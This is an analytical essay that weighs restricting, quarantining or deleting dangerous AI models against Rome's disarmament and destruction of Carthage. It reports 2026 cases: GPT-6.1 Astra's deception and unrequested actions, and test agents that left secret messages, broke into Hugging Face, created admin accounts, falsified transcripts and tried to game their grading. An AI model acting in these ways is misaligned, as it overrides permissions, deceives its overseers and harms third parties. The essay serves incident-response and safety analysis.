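# Destroying or Keeping a Dangerous AI Model: What the Destruction of Carthage Suggests

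## What an AI model is and how one comes to be judged dangerous

A company sometimes finds, after training an AI model, that the model is dangerous. It can then let a limited set of people use the model, cut everyone off, lock the model away or destroy it. The choice is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because they cost the most to make, do the most useful work and could do the most damage. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, faced some version of this choice at least three times between July and September 2026.

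Rulers and generals had to make decisions of this kind long before computers. In 149 BC the North African city of Carthage gave up its weapons on the orders of Rome, which feared what the city could do. By 146 BC Rome had destroyed Carthage anyway and killed or enslaved its people. Historians know how that turned out, but nobody can yet say how deleting a frontier model would. The comparison is limited because a war fleet, unlike a model, could not be copied overnight, and the fate of one ancient city proves nothing about software. But Carthage and later attempts to destroy a rival's capacity show which questions mattered to the result, and most of those questions also apply to AI.

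### Weights, copies and instances

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes training as a long process of correction. The developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes so that later attempts are slightly better. When the developer stops, the weights stay fixed, and that long list of numbers is the model. Because nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, a developer can finish it and only then discover what it can do.

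Training usually runs in stages. An expensive early stage produces a base model with broad abilities. Later stages, called post-training, improve some of those abilities and shape how the model behaves, such as what it refuses to do or how it goes about a long task. Several models can therefore share a base but behave quite differently.

The weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, about as much as an ordinary hard disk holds. Developers also save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training and keep duplicates on the servers that answer customers' requests. In practice, "a model" is therefore many copies in several places.

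None of these copies does anything while it sits on a disk. To use a model, someone has to load its weights into the memory of specialised chips, which then compute a response to each request. A running copy is called an instance, and a developer with enough chips can run thousands at once. If the developer switches off every instance, the model stops acting, but anyone with the file and enough computers can start it again. Once every instance really is off, deleting the model does nothing more to prevent harm today, but it removes the chance that somebody runs the model later, whether a thief, a careless colleague or the same company under new management.

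That chance is worrying because the file is valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost and pays only for the computers to run them.

This report uses "capacity" for the thing that can do harm now, such as a fleet, a reactor or a set of model weights, and "productive knowledge" for what a builder needs to make it again: methods, data, code, records and skilled people. Once the capacity is gone, its owner can do no harm with it until somebody builds another. Productive knowledge often outlasts the capacity, since a shipwright still knows how to build ships after one is burned.

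### How a model's abilities reach other people

An outsider can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger one's outputs. Ordinary customer access is enough to send the stronger model a great many requests and collect the answers. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* describes a joint warning on the practice from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to CyberScoop, the three agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and call this the core of those companies' development strategy.

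That accusation comes from one side in a commercial and political rivalry. But even the American government does not describe distillation as a way to copy a model completely. In April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the imitators cannot reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). They get similar models that they can sell more cheaply, and they can leave out the original's safeguards. Every month of public access to a dangerous model may therefore have already passed some of the danger on to imitations, which remain after the developer deletes the original.

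Nobody needs to imitate an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are freely available for download. There are good reasons to publish weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that doing so spreads power more widely and lets outside researchers study safety. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign.

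Open-weight models "come with no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). After publishing one, the developer can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says that halting downloads can still slow the spread. It also reports that users can undo safeguards added after training, including those meant to resist tampering, in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Removing harmful material from the training data held up more than ten times better in the institute's research, but the developer must do this before training begins.

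Even if a company keeps a dangerous model secure, a comparable open-weight model may appear on the internet within a year. The Singapore Consensus finds that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the leading closed ones, and Perrigo gives a common estimate of three to six months.

### Two grounds for calling a model dangerous

A model can be dangerous because of what a malicious user could do with it, or because of what it tends to do by itself when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The second is usually called misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the two separately, as "malicious use" and "malfunctions". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra likewise promises protection against harmful cyber actions "due to misuse or misalignment".

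OpenAI worried about GPT-6 Astra mainly because of what it could do. In early August 2026 the company ran internal tests and announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed the model's development while it built up safeguards. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model meets the "critical" threshold if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 3 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model anyway, with stronger protections.

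Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release the model in phases, starting with businesses so that they could repair their vulnerabilities. Anthropic had already done something similar with its model Claude Mythos. According to MacRumors (2026), only selected companies may use Mythos because it can both find security flaws and exploit them. The reasoning is sound, within limits. A model that finds security flaws helps whoever holds it, attacker or defender, so it matters a good deal who gets it and in what order. Destroying the model would also take it away from defenders.

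GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, had a different fault. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had been due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Selecting customers carefully would not have solved this, because even a well-intentioned hospital would have received a deceptive model.

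OpenAI therefore held the model back from everyone. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the company said it would still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a new frontier model for users' hardest projects. More training is a natural remedy for bad behaviour, but it helps much less when a model's only fault is that it is very good at finding security flaws. The developer can teach such a model to refuse suspicious requests but cannot remove the skill without making the model worse at legitimate work.

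The two kinds of danger also differ once the model is switched off. If a model can break into well-protected systems, a thief would badly want its weights, so they need guarding for as long as the model is better at this than any that the public can download. A tendency to deceive wouldn't make the weights more attractive to a thief, but it matters when someone runs the model, most likely an employee of the company that made it.

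A model can be dangerous on both grounds, and deception is a more serious problem in a more capable model. GPT-6.1 Astra was very capable. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records OpenAI's statement that the model had made leaps in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against its unauthorised behaviour. Developers can also mistake one kind of danger for the other. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the episode primarily as a security issue, and only later recognised that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A developer that treats such an episode only as a security issue will repair its network and leave the model unchanged.

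When a model is judged dangerous because of its capabilities, this often means that the developer could not show it to be safe. OpenAI was in this position in August. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so were several developers in 2025, who added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This is a reasonable safety policy, but it will sometimes label a harmless model dangerous.

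Tendencies are harder still to establish. The same report warns that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk in the world, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Two careful testers reached very different results with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI judged it better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Less than a month later, as Jackson recounts, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result difficult to interpret. Both findings may well be right, since the tests were different. But another laboratory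 might have reached the opposite view, so anyone deciding whether to destroy a model based on one laboratory's tests has a strong reason to ask which decisions can be reversed.

### Four options and which of them can be reversed

| Option | What the developer does | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | Lets only selected users run the model, or allows only selected purposes, under safeguards | Yes, by widening or narrowing access |
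| Withdrawal | Ends users' access but keeps the weights | Yes, by restoring access |
| Quarantine | Encrypts the weights, switches the model off and lets nobody run it without special approval | Yes, while a copy and its key survive |
| Deletion | Makes every copy of the weights unrecoverable | No |

Real cases do not always fit the table neatly. GPT-6.1 Astra had no users, so strictly speaking OpenAI did not withdraw it, but the result was much the same, since the company had the model and the public did not. Withdrawal also lets the developer's own staff keep running the model. That may be good enough when the worry is that some customers are criminals, but it is a poor answer to a model that misbehaves on its own, because such a model can also do so inside the company. Quarantine restricts the staff's access too, and OpenAI chose it for the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face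 break-in. The company states that the prototype was "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access (OpenAI, 2026).

Withdrawing access to a model does not undo what a permitted user has already done with it, such as distilling it or using it to break into a bank. Quarantine depends on controlling the encryption key. A company that loses the only key to its encrypted weights has in effect deleted them, and if the key leaks along with the file, the model is no longer quarantined.

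Deleting a model's weights is permanent, and so is publishing them. But deletion destroys only one particular set of numbers. With enough money and time, a developer that still has the data, the code and the people can train another model with much the same abilities, and so can a competitor that never had the original.

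## How Rome destroyed Carthage and what that achieved

Rome ran into the same difficulty in 149 BC, when it took away Carthage's weapons and the Carthaginians, who still had their workshops and craftsmen, began making new ones at once. Rome then fought for three years, and by the end it had destroyed a whole society along with the arsenal.

No Carthaginian account of the war survives. The best witness is the Greek historian Polybius, who was with the Roman army at the siege. But he was also a friend of its commander, Scipio Aemilianus, and his account, *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE*, survives only in fragments. The only continuous narrative, *Punic Wars 11-20*, is by Appian, another Greek, who wrote about three centuries later and probably relied on Polybius. Appian gives both sides long speeches. Polybius thought historians should record only what people had really said, but Appian's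 speeches are safest to read as his own idea of the arguments.

### From the treaty of 201 BC to the war

Rome and Carthage had already fought two long wars for control of the western Mediterranean. In the second, the Carthaginian general Hannibal spent sixteen years in Italy and, by Appian's count, destroyed 400 towns and killed 300,000 men in battle. Some senators in 149 BC were old enough to remember that war.

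Under the peace of 201 BC, Carthage gave up its overseas possessions, its war elephants and nearly all its warships. It could keep ten warships, or twelve according to the geographer Strabo (*Strabo on Carthage*). It had to pay Rome 10,000 talents of silver, roughly 260 tonnes, over fifty years. It could not go to war outside Africa at all, or inside Africa without Rome's permission. The treaty took away most of Carthage's capacity for war but left it its harbour, trade and craftsmen. Carthage did not fight Rome for the next half century.

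It did have trouble with Masinissa, the king of neighbouring Numidia and an ally of Rome. The treaty left some borders vague, and Masinissa used this to take Carthaginian land. Carthage could not legally fight back, so it appealed to Rome, whose envoys usually ruled for the king. *Carthago delenda est* (Vogel-Weidemann, 1989), a study of the war's causes, quotes Polybius's explanation that the envoys believed ruling against Carthage was in their own interest.

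In the winter of 151–150 BC Carthage finally fought Masinissa without Rome's permission, and lost. The Carthaginian envoys in Appian's account say that 50,000 men died of hunger. Carthage had broken the treaty, which gave Rome a legal ground for war. Carthage's fifty years of payments to Rome were also ending, and Vogel-Weidemann points out that Rome would lose some of its control over Carthage's affairs when they did.

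To appease Rome, the Carthaginians condemned their general Hasdrubal to death and asked how they could atone. The Senate replied that they must satisfy the Roman people. When they asked how, it told them that they knew perfectly well. Then Utica, the largest city in Africa after Carthage, went over to Rome and gave it a harbour within easy reach of Carthage. Rome declared war and sent both consuls, its chief magistrates, with an army. According to Appian, they carried secret orders not to stop until they had razed Carthage.

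### Three demands, each revealed after the last

Carthage surrendered without conditions before any fighting began. Polybius explains that people who surrendered to Rome in this way gave up everything, including their land, harbours, temples and tombs. The Senate then said the Carthaginians could keep their freedom, laws and territory if they sent 300 sons of leading families as hostages within thirty days and obeyed whatever the consuls ordered next. People in Carthage were alarmed that these terms did not mention the city itself, but they sent the hostages.

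The consuls landed at Utica and demanded all of Carthage's weapons, public and private. The envoys objected that Hasdrubal, the general Carthage had condemned, was camped near the city with 20,000 men, and that they would have nothing to fight him with. The consul Censorinus said he would deal with Hasdrubal. So the Carthaginians carted armour for 200,000 men, a vast number of javelins and 2,000 catapults to the Roman camp.

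Censorinus waited until then to announce the last demand. The Carthaginians were to leave their city, which Rome would raze, and settle anywhere in their own territory at least ten miles from the sea.

In the speech that Appian gives him, Censorinus defends the order to move inland as a precaution. He says the empty dockyards and barracks would always remind the Carthaginians of what they had lost and make them want it back. He also says that Rome would leave the tombs alone and that it regarded the people as Carthage, not the ground and buildings. Whoever composed the speech understood that disarming a city with a great harbour does little to remove the danger it poses. But many Carthaginians depended on the sea for their living and could not have made one inland. They had also already given up their children and their arms in return for a promise, so they had little reason to think that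 obeying again would save them.

### How a disarmed city rearmed

The Carthaginian senate declared war the same day. It freed the slaves and asked Hasdrubal to forget his death sentence and take command outside the walls. Men and women turned the temples and every open space into workshops and worked in shifts day and night. The women cut off their hair to make cords for the catapults. Appian and Strabo both give figures for what Carthage had surrendered and what it now produced.

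| | Appian | Strabo |
|---|---|---|
| Suits of armour surrendered | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Catapults surrendered | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Shields made each day | 100 | 140 |
| Swords made each day | 300 | 300 |
| Spears or javelins made each day | 500 | 500 |
| Catapult missiles made each day | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Strabo's and Appian's lists are too alike to be independent. Both writers probably used the same lost account, so Strabo's figures do not confirm Appian's, and the figures may all be guesses made at the time.

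If the numbers are roughly right, the city rearmed quickly but only in part. At 100 shields a day, the workshops would have needed about five and a half years to make 200,000, but only ten months to make 30,000, enough for all the soldiers Appian later puts under Hasdrubal's command in the siege. Even that smaller number would have helped considerably in defending a city with walls forty-five feet high.

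The consuls helped the Carthaginians by waiting to attack. Appian suggests that the consuls either were reluctant to do something so terrible or assumed they could take an unarmed city whenever they liked. When they did attack, the defenders had new weapons, and the Romans ran. Hasdrubal's army had also kept its arms, and it controlled most of the countryside and sent food into the city.

Building a fleet took longer. In 147 BC, while the Romans were blocking the harbour mouth with an embankment, the Carthaginians secretly dug a second exit to the sea and built warships from old timber. Prisoners could tell the Romans only that there was loud noise in the harbour day and night. Then fifty triremes, warships with three banks of oars, came out at dawn with many smaller vessels.

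Strabo says the Carthaginians built the fleet of 120 ships in two months. He also says they had stored the timber in advance and kept skilled workmen at public expense, waiting for such a chance. The claim about preparations is suspect because it suits the Roman view that Carthage had been plotting all along. But even after the treaty had limited Carthage to ten or twelve warships for more than fifty years, people in the city could still build a fleet during a siege.

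### The siege and the fall of the city

For two years the war went badly for Rome. Its assaults failed and sickness broke out in one of its camps. The Carthaginians filled small boats with dry twigs, pitch and sulfur, set them on fire and let the wind carry them into the Roman ships, nearly destroying the whole fleet.

Scipio Aemilianus became consul in 147 BC, although he was below the legal age, and took over the command. In twenty days and nights, his soldiers built a fortified line across the neck of land that joined Carthage's peninsula to the rest of Africa, cutting the road that brought in most of the city's food. The embankment was meant to stop supplies from coming in through the harbour.

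Appian thinks the new Carthaginian fleet could have captured every Roman ship on the morning it appeared, because the crews were away at the siege works. Instead it sailed about for show and went home. Three days later it came out to fight. Neither side won, but as the Carthaginians retreated, their small boats jammed the new harbour entrance, and the Romans badly damaged the warships stuck outside. That winter Scipio's forces took Nepheris, the base from which the field army had been supplying the city. Appian says 70,000 people died there, many of them civilians.

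The Romans began their final assault in the spring of 146 BC. They fought their way up three streets towards the citadel, house by house and across the roofs, and then set the streets on fire with people still hiding in the buildings. This went on for six days. On the seventh, a group of Carthaginians asked Scipio to spare everyone who wished to leave the citadel, and 50,000 men and women came out.

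Appian does not say what happened to the Carthaginians whom Rome captured. The usual account is that Rome sold them as slaves. Nobody knows how many people had died, because the city's population is unknown. Strabo puts it at 700,000, and modern estimates range from 90,000 to 800,000. Some Carthaginians escaped both death and slavery. The historian Hoyos notes that many had fled to Numidia during the war and that others had defected to the Romans. Hasdrubal-Cleitomachus, a Carthaginian philosopher in Athens, wrote a work of consolation for the survivors.

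### What Rome kept, and the story about salt

The Senate ordered Scipio to destroy what was left of Carthage and forbade anyone to live there. It made the surrounding territory a Roman province, gave some of the best land to Utica and taxed most of the rest.

Pliny the Elder, a Roman encyclopedist of the first century AD, wrote in book 18 of his *Natural History* that the Senate gave Carthage's libraries to the minor kings of Africa, except for 28 volumes on farming by a Carthaginian named Mago. It had those translated into Latin, even though Cato, the senator who had pressed hardest for the city's destruction, had already written a farming manual. So even while destroying the city, the Romans could see that some of its knowledge was useful and harmless. That was easy to judge for books about farming, but it would be harder for notes on how a model became good at breaking into computers.

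Roman soldiers did not sow the ruins of Carthage with salt so that nothing would grow, although this is the best-known detail of the city's destruction. The historian R. T. Ridley showed in 1986 that no ancient author mentions the salting, and that the story owes much of its modern popularity to the *Cambridge Ancient History* of 1930. Salting the ground would also have made little sense, because the Senate was about to give the district's farmland to an ally.

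The ban on living there did not last either. About 25 years later the reformer Gaius Gracchus tried to settle 6,000 colonists near the site, in a colony he named Junonia (Plutarch, 1921, *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus*). The Senate stopped the settlement after reports that wolves had torn up the boundary markers. Appian writes that the emperor Augustus founded a lasting Roman city 102 years after the destruction, following a plan of Julius Caesar's, while Strabo credits Caesar himself. Strabo, who was alive at the time, wrote that the new Carthage was as prosperous as any city in the region. Its harbour and farmland were as good as before, but its people were now subjects of Rome.

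### Cato, Nasica and the case for keeping an enemy

Roman senators argued about Carthage for several years before the war. In about 152 BC Cato, then in his eighties, went to Africa with a delegation to look into its quarrel with Masinissa. He expected a poor and humbled city but, according to Plutarch (*Life of Cato the Elder*, 26), found a rich one full of fighting men and weapons. He told the Senate that defeat had cured the Carthaginians of recklessness without weakening them, and had probably made them better at war.

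In the next chapter, *Life of Cato the Elder, 27*, Cato drops a fresh African fig on the Senate floor and remarks that it grew only three days' sail from Rome. From then on he ended every speech, whatever the subject, by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Vogel-Weidemann reports that the familiar Latin version, "Carthago delenda est", first appeared as a fixed phrase around 1800. She also prints a fragment of one of Cato's real speeches. Someone who prepares everything so that he can make war on me whenever he likes, Cato argued, "is already my enemy even though he is not yet using arms". On this view, the ability to attack is enough to make a state an enemy, and nobody needs to wait for evidence of what it intends.

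Publius Scipio Nasica, twice consul, ended his own speeches by saying that Carthage must be spared. Plutarch explains that Nasica thought success was making the Roman people arrogant and hard to govern. He believed they would be restrained by fear of Carthage, which could not conquer Rome but was too strong to ignore. Cato agreed that the Romans were behaving badly, but argued that a people drunk on power was in no state to have a dangerous neighbour. He wanted Rome to remove the threat from abroad so that it could attend to its faults at home.

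Nasica may never have said any of this. Vogel-Weidemann reports that several scholars think later writers invented or exaggerated the argument about fear because they had come to date Rome's decline from the fall of Carthage. An ancient summary of the Roman historian Livy gives Nasica a simpler objection, that Rome did not yet have a just cause for war. However, Appian writes in Perseids' *Punic Wars* that some people thought Scipio Africanus, who had defeated Hannibal, also wanted to preserve a rival to Rome, and that Cato publicly said he did. If so, the idea was older than the debate of the 150s. But Appian's account does not settle the matter, because he is one of the late writers whose reliability is in doubt.

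Most of the evidence for the prediction, whoever thought of it, is the timing. In 133 BC, thirteen years after Carthage fell, a mob of senators led by Nasica's own son beat the reformer Tiberius Gracchus to death. Civil wars followed, and within a century or so the Republic was gone. But Rome still had frightening enemies after 146 BC, and fear of them did not stop Romans from fighting each other. When Mithridates, a king in what is now Turkey, overran Roman Asia in 88 BC, two Roman generals quarrelled over who should command against him, and one of them marched his army on Rome. The wealth and the ambitious generals that did so much to bring down the Republic came from decades of conquest in many places, and a surviving Carthage would hardly have prevented them.

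A better point in Nasica's case is that a danger can be small enough to live with. He thought Rome could contain Carthage, and that the city was more useful intact than destroyed.

### Was Carthage still dangerous in 149 BC?

Whether Rome had reason to fear Carthage depends on what Carthage could do and what it meant to do, and there is much better evidence about its abilities than its intentions. Archaeologists have found that the city reached its peak in the fifty years before its destruction, which older historians thought was a time of decline. Its port was fully developed only then, and excavators found the remains of shipsheds. Vogel-Weidemann argues that if Carthage was preparing for war by 150 BC, its main opponent must have been Rome, since a navy would have been little use against Masinissa. She concludes that the Romans had good reason to fear a revival.

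In 149 BC Carthage was probably a serious opponent on its own ground but no danger to the city of Rome, though it might have become one in a generation. It had just lost an army to a neighbouring king, who would have threatened it from behind in any war with Rome. When war came it had no allies and no mercenaries, and the envoys in Appian's account insist that it had no warships either. It held out for three years behind enormous walls, but that does not show it could have invaded Italy. The 200,000 suits of armour are evidence of wealth and perhaps ambition, but not of an army that size.

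The consuls made their last demand when Carthage had already surrendered its weapons and they held 300 hostages. The question was whether a disarmed Carthage would be dangerous later, and how soon. According to Polybius, the Romans had decided on war well before they had a decent reason to give the rest of the world, and they nearly dropped the plan because they disagreed about how it would look.

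Historians have proposed other motives, including trade, revenge and fear of what Numidia might become after Masinissa's death. Vogel-Weidemann thinks calculated policy mattered as well as fear, because Rome destroyed the Greek city of Corinth in the same year and may have wanted to set an example. If so, the danger from Carthage was partly an excuse. A government or company that calls a rival's AI model too dangerous to exist may be right, but it may also have something to gain.

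### What the Greeks thought of it

*Polybius Book 36.9 and 17* reports four opinions that were going round Greece after Carthage fell. Some people admired the Romans for their foresight. They argued that Carthage had always contested Rome's supremacy and would do so again if it had the chance, so destroying it was sensible.

Others thought that a lust for domination was corrupting Rome, as it had corrupted Athens and Sparta. In their view, the Romans used to fight only until an enemy admitted defeat and agreed to obey, but had now destroyed a people who had done them no immediate wrong and had accepted every condition.

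Other Greeks objected mainly to the method, which they saw as the behaviour of a despot. The Romans prided themselves on fighting openly, yet they had revealed their demands to Carthage one at a time and hidden the rest until the city had no hope of help.

Rome's defenders answered that because Carthage had surrendered unconditionally, Rome could legally give it any order and use force when it refused. They also said Rome was not guilty of impiety (an offence against the gods, one's parents or the dead), treachery (breaking a sworn or written agreement) or injustice (acting against law and custom).

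Polybius does not say in this passage which view he held. The legal defence is clever, but it is hard to reconcile with his account of the surrender, in which the Senate promised the Carthaginians their freedom, their laws and their territory. Rome could technically keep that promise and still level the city, but few people in Carthage can have understood it that way, and the Senate surely knew this. Even if the defence shows that Rome had a right to destroy Carthage, it does not show that doing so was wise.

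### What the destruction achieved

By Cato's standard, the destruction of Carthage was a complete success, because no Carthaginian army or fleet ever threatened Rome again. Appian writes that when the news arrived, crowds spent the whole night in the streets of Rome, hugging one another and asking whether it was true.

The threat from Carthage ended because Rome killed, enslaved or scattered the people who knew how to make weapons, build ships and run a state, then put a governor in charge of the land and kept it empty of Carthaginians. Taking the weapons had not been enough, since the Carthaginians replaced enough of them to fight for three years. Rome's success is therefore evidence that destroying a capacity can last when the knowledge needed to rebuild it is destroyed too. The rearmament suggests that destroying the capacity alone would not have been enough.

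The treaty of 201 BC had limited Carthage's forces without destroying the city, and it kept the peace between Rome and Carthage for about fifty years. It is impossible to know whether a second treaty would have worked as well. Masinissa was almost ninety, and the Romans did not know what his sons would do with Numidia or what Carthage would do after his death. Even so, Rome could have stopped after the second demand, when it already held Carthage's hostages and weapons, and waited to see what happened. It could still have attacked if Carthage began to rearm, but it could not try the milder policy after destroying the city.

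### Where a model differs from a city

Carthage stood in one place, and Scipio could build a wall across the only road to it. The Carthaginians could not make a second city and hide it. A model is a file that can be copied, so a developer can delete every copy it knows about and still fail because another one exists.

The same fact makes a model much easier to keep. If Rome had spared Carthage, it would have had to live beside several hundred thousand people who traded, quarrelled with their neighbours and grew richer every year. Even the treaty of 201 BC, the closest Rome came to quarantining Carthage, required hostages, annual payments and repeated visits from Roman envoys. Encrypted weights on a disconnected disk need guards, but they do not grow stronger. Cato's argument that an enemy was using the peace to prepare for war does not apply to a model that is switched off, though it may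 apply to the people who hold the key.

A model also has no inhabitants, whereas most of what was terrible about the end of Carthage happened to people. Some philosophers think that AI systems could come to have interests, which would complicate this point, but the comparison doesn't depend on whether they are right. A developer can consider deletion for reasons that would never have justified what Scipio's soldiers did.

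Rome got rid of Carthage's shipwrights along with its ships. Deleting an AI model cannot do the same, because the company still has the engineers who made it.

Finally, by 146 BC no other state in the western Mediterranean could have taken Carthage's place, and Rome was strong enough to crush any that tried. AI developers are not in that position. If OpenAI had deleted GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, Anthropic would still have had Claude Mythos.

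## Stopping a dangerous model before deciding its fate

Rome could have stopped short of destroying Carthage once it had disarmed the city. A company with a dangerous AI model can stop short of deleting it much more easily, because it can switch the model off within hours and switch it on again if the alarm was false. It should switch the model off at once and decide whether to delete it after somebody has worked out what happened.

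A company loses some work and computer time if it stops a harmless model, but if it deletes a model by mistake, it can't get the model back and loses the best evidence of how it behaves. Deletion would prevent later misuse, but that is rarely the most urgent danger in the first week.

There are exceptions, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone steals the weights during a month's investigation, and a 1 in 10 chance that the investigation shows deletion would be a mistake. Waiting is then better unless a theft would do more than 100 times as much harm as a mistaken deletion, as it might if the model could help someone start an epidemic. If intruders are already inside the company's network, the chance of theft is far higher than 1 in 1,000. Deleting within days could be right in such a case, but the company should still save the logs first.

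### The first hours and days

A company with good reason to think that a model is dangerous should take five steps:

1. Halt every running instance, including those in tests and training.
2. Cut off customers, staff and any automated system that could start new instances.
3. Revoke the passwords and digital keys that the model has used or obtained.
4. Preserve the logs, transcripts and checkpoints.
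5. Name the people who may restart anything.

Stopping a dangerous model's running instances removes most of the immediate danger. In July 2026, AI agents, which are instances that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools, broke into Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. An inquiry led by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could not explain why (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). All eleven agents that it classed as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by the time of that stoppage, and activity had fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

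Cutting off access is simple when nobody outside the company uses the model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Revoking credentials takes more work, because a stolen password still works after the instance that stole it is shut down. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the company's systems, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Cleaning up can easily destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt an affected server in early July, it also wiped the messages that agents had been leaving for one another there. It had saved the old server's storage first, which is presumably how it later dated the first file the agents left to 20 April. METR studied a copy of the later messages from 20 July, when agents had already gained enough control of OpenAI's systems that METR could not rule out tampering. METR also found that agents had falsified entries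 in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, apparently as small trials. A developer should therefore copy its records early and keep the copies where the model cannot alter them.

The people who may restart the model need to know everything their colleagues know about it. OpenAI's experience in July shows what can happen when they do not.

### From the first warning to quarantine

The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1, and METR calls it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". METR estimates that it powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran with fewer safeguards in these tests, powered most or all of the others.

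| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders take the affected server offline, save its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
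| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the model's family and locked down the weights |
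| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of Internal Model 1 and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family |

OpenAI locked down the weights four days after the 19 July alert, but 26 days after the 27 June alert. It could evidently act fast once it understood the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in June responders had already traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but they let the test continue.

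The restart on 7 July was the more harmful mistake. OpenAI had stopped the tests, fixed the faults it had found in the server and then run the same model again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Some of their colleagues had known of it for about six weeks. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart and inside Hugging Face four days after it.

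Leaving the test off for a few more days would have disrupted OpenAI's work very little, and asking every team what it had seen would have disrupted it even less. This is easier to see in hindsight, because a large company gets many alerts and no outsider had reported any harm by 27 June.

OpenAI's understanding of the break-in changed during those weeks. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Four days later it announced that its own models had carried out the break-in to get the answers to a test. In August METR concluded from the transcripts that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was marked so that they could fool the marking. An AI system did much of the sorting behind that conclusion, and METR had no time to check it in detail. Still, the distinction matters when deciding the model's fate,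 because a model that looks up answers may need only a better-designed test, while one that tries to deceive its examiners is harder to trust even after extensive retraining. If OpenAI had destroyed the transcripts along with the model in July, its first explanation might have gone unchallenged.

The checkpoint that turned up on 29 July is another reason not to hurry. OpenAI had locked down the family's weights on 23 July and told the public on 28 July that Internal Model 1 was out of use. The checkpoint may not have been a copy of Internal Model 1. But if OpenAI had tried to delete the whole family on 23 July, it would have missed at least one member and might have stopped looking.

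### Pausing other models and the half-hour rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet immediately after the incident, not just runs of the model that had misbehaved. It soon reopened a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could safely resume. Safety research was among the first work it moved to the new, more secure systems.

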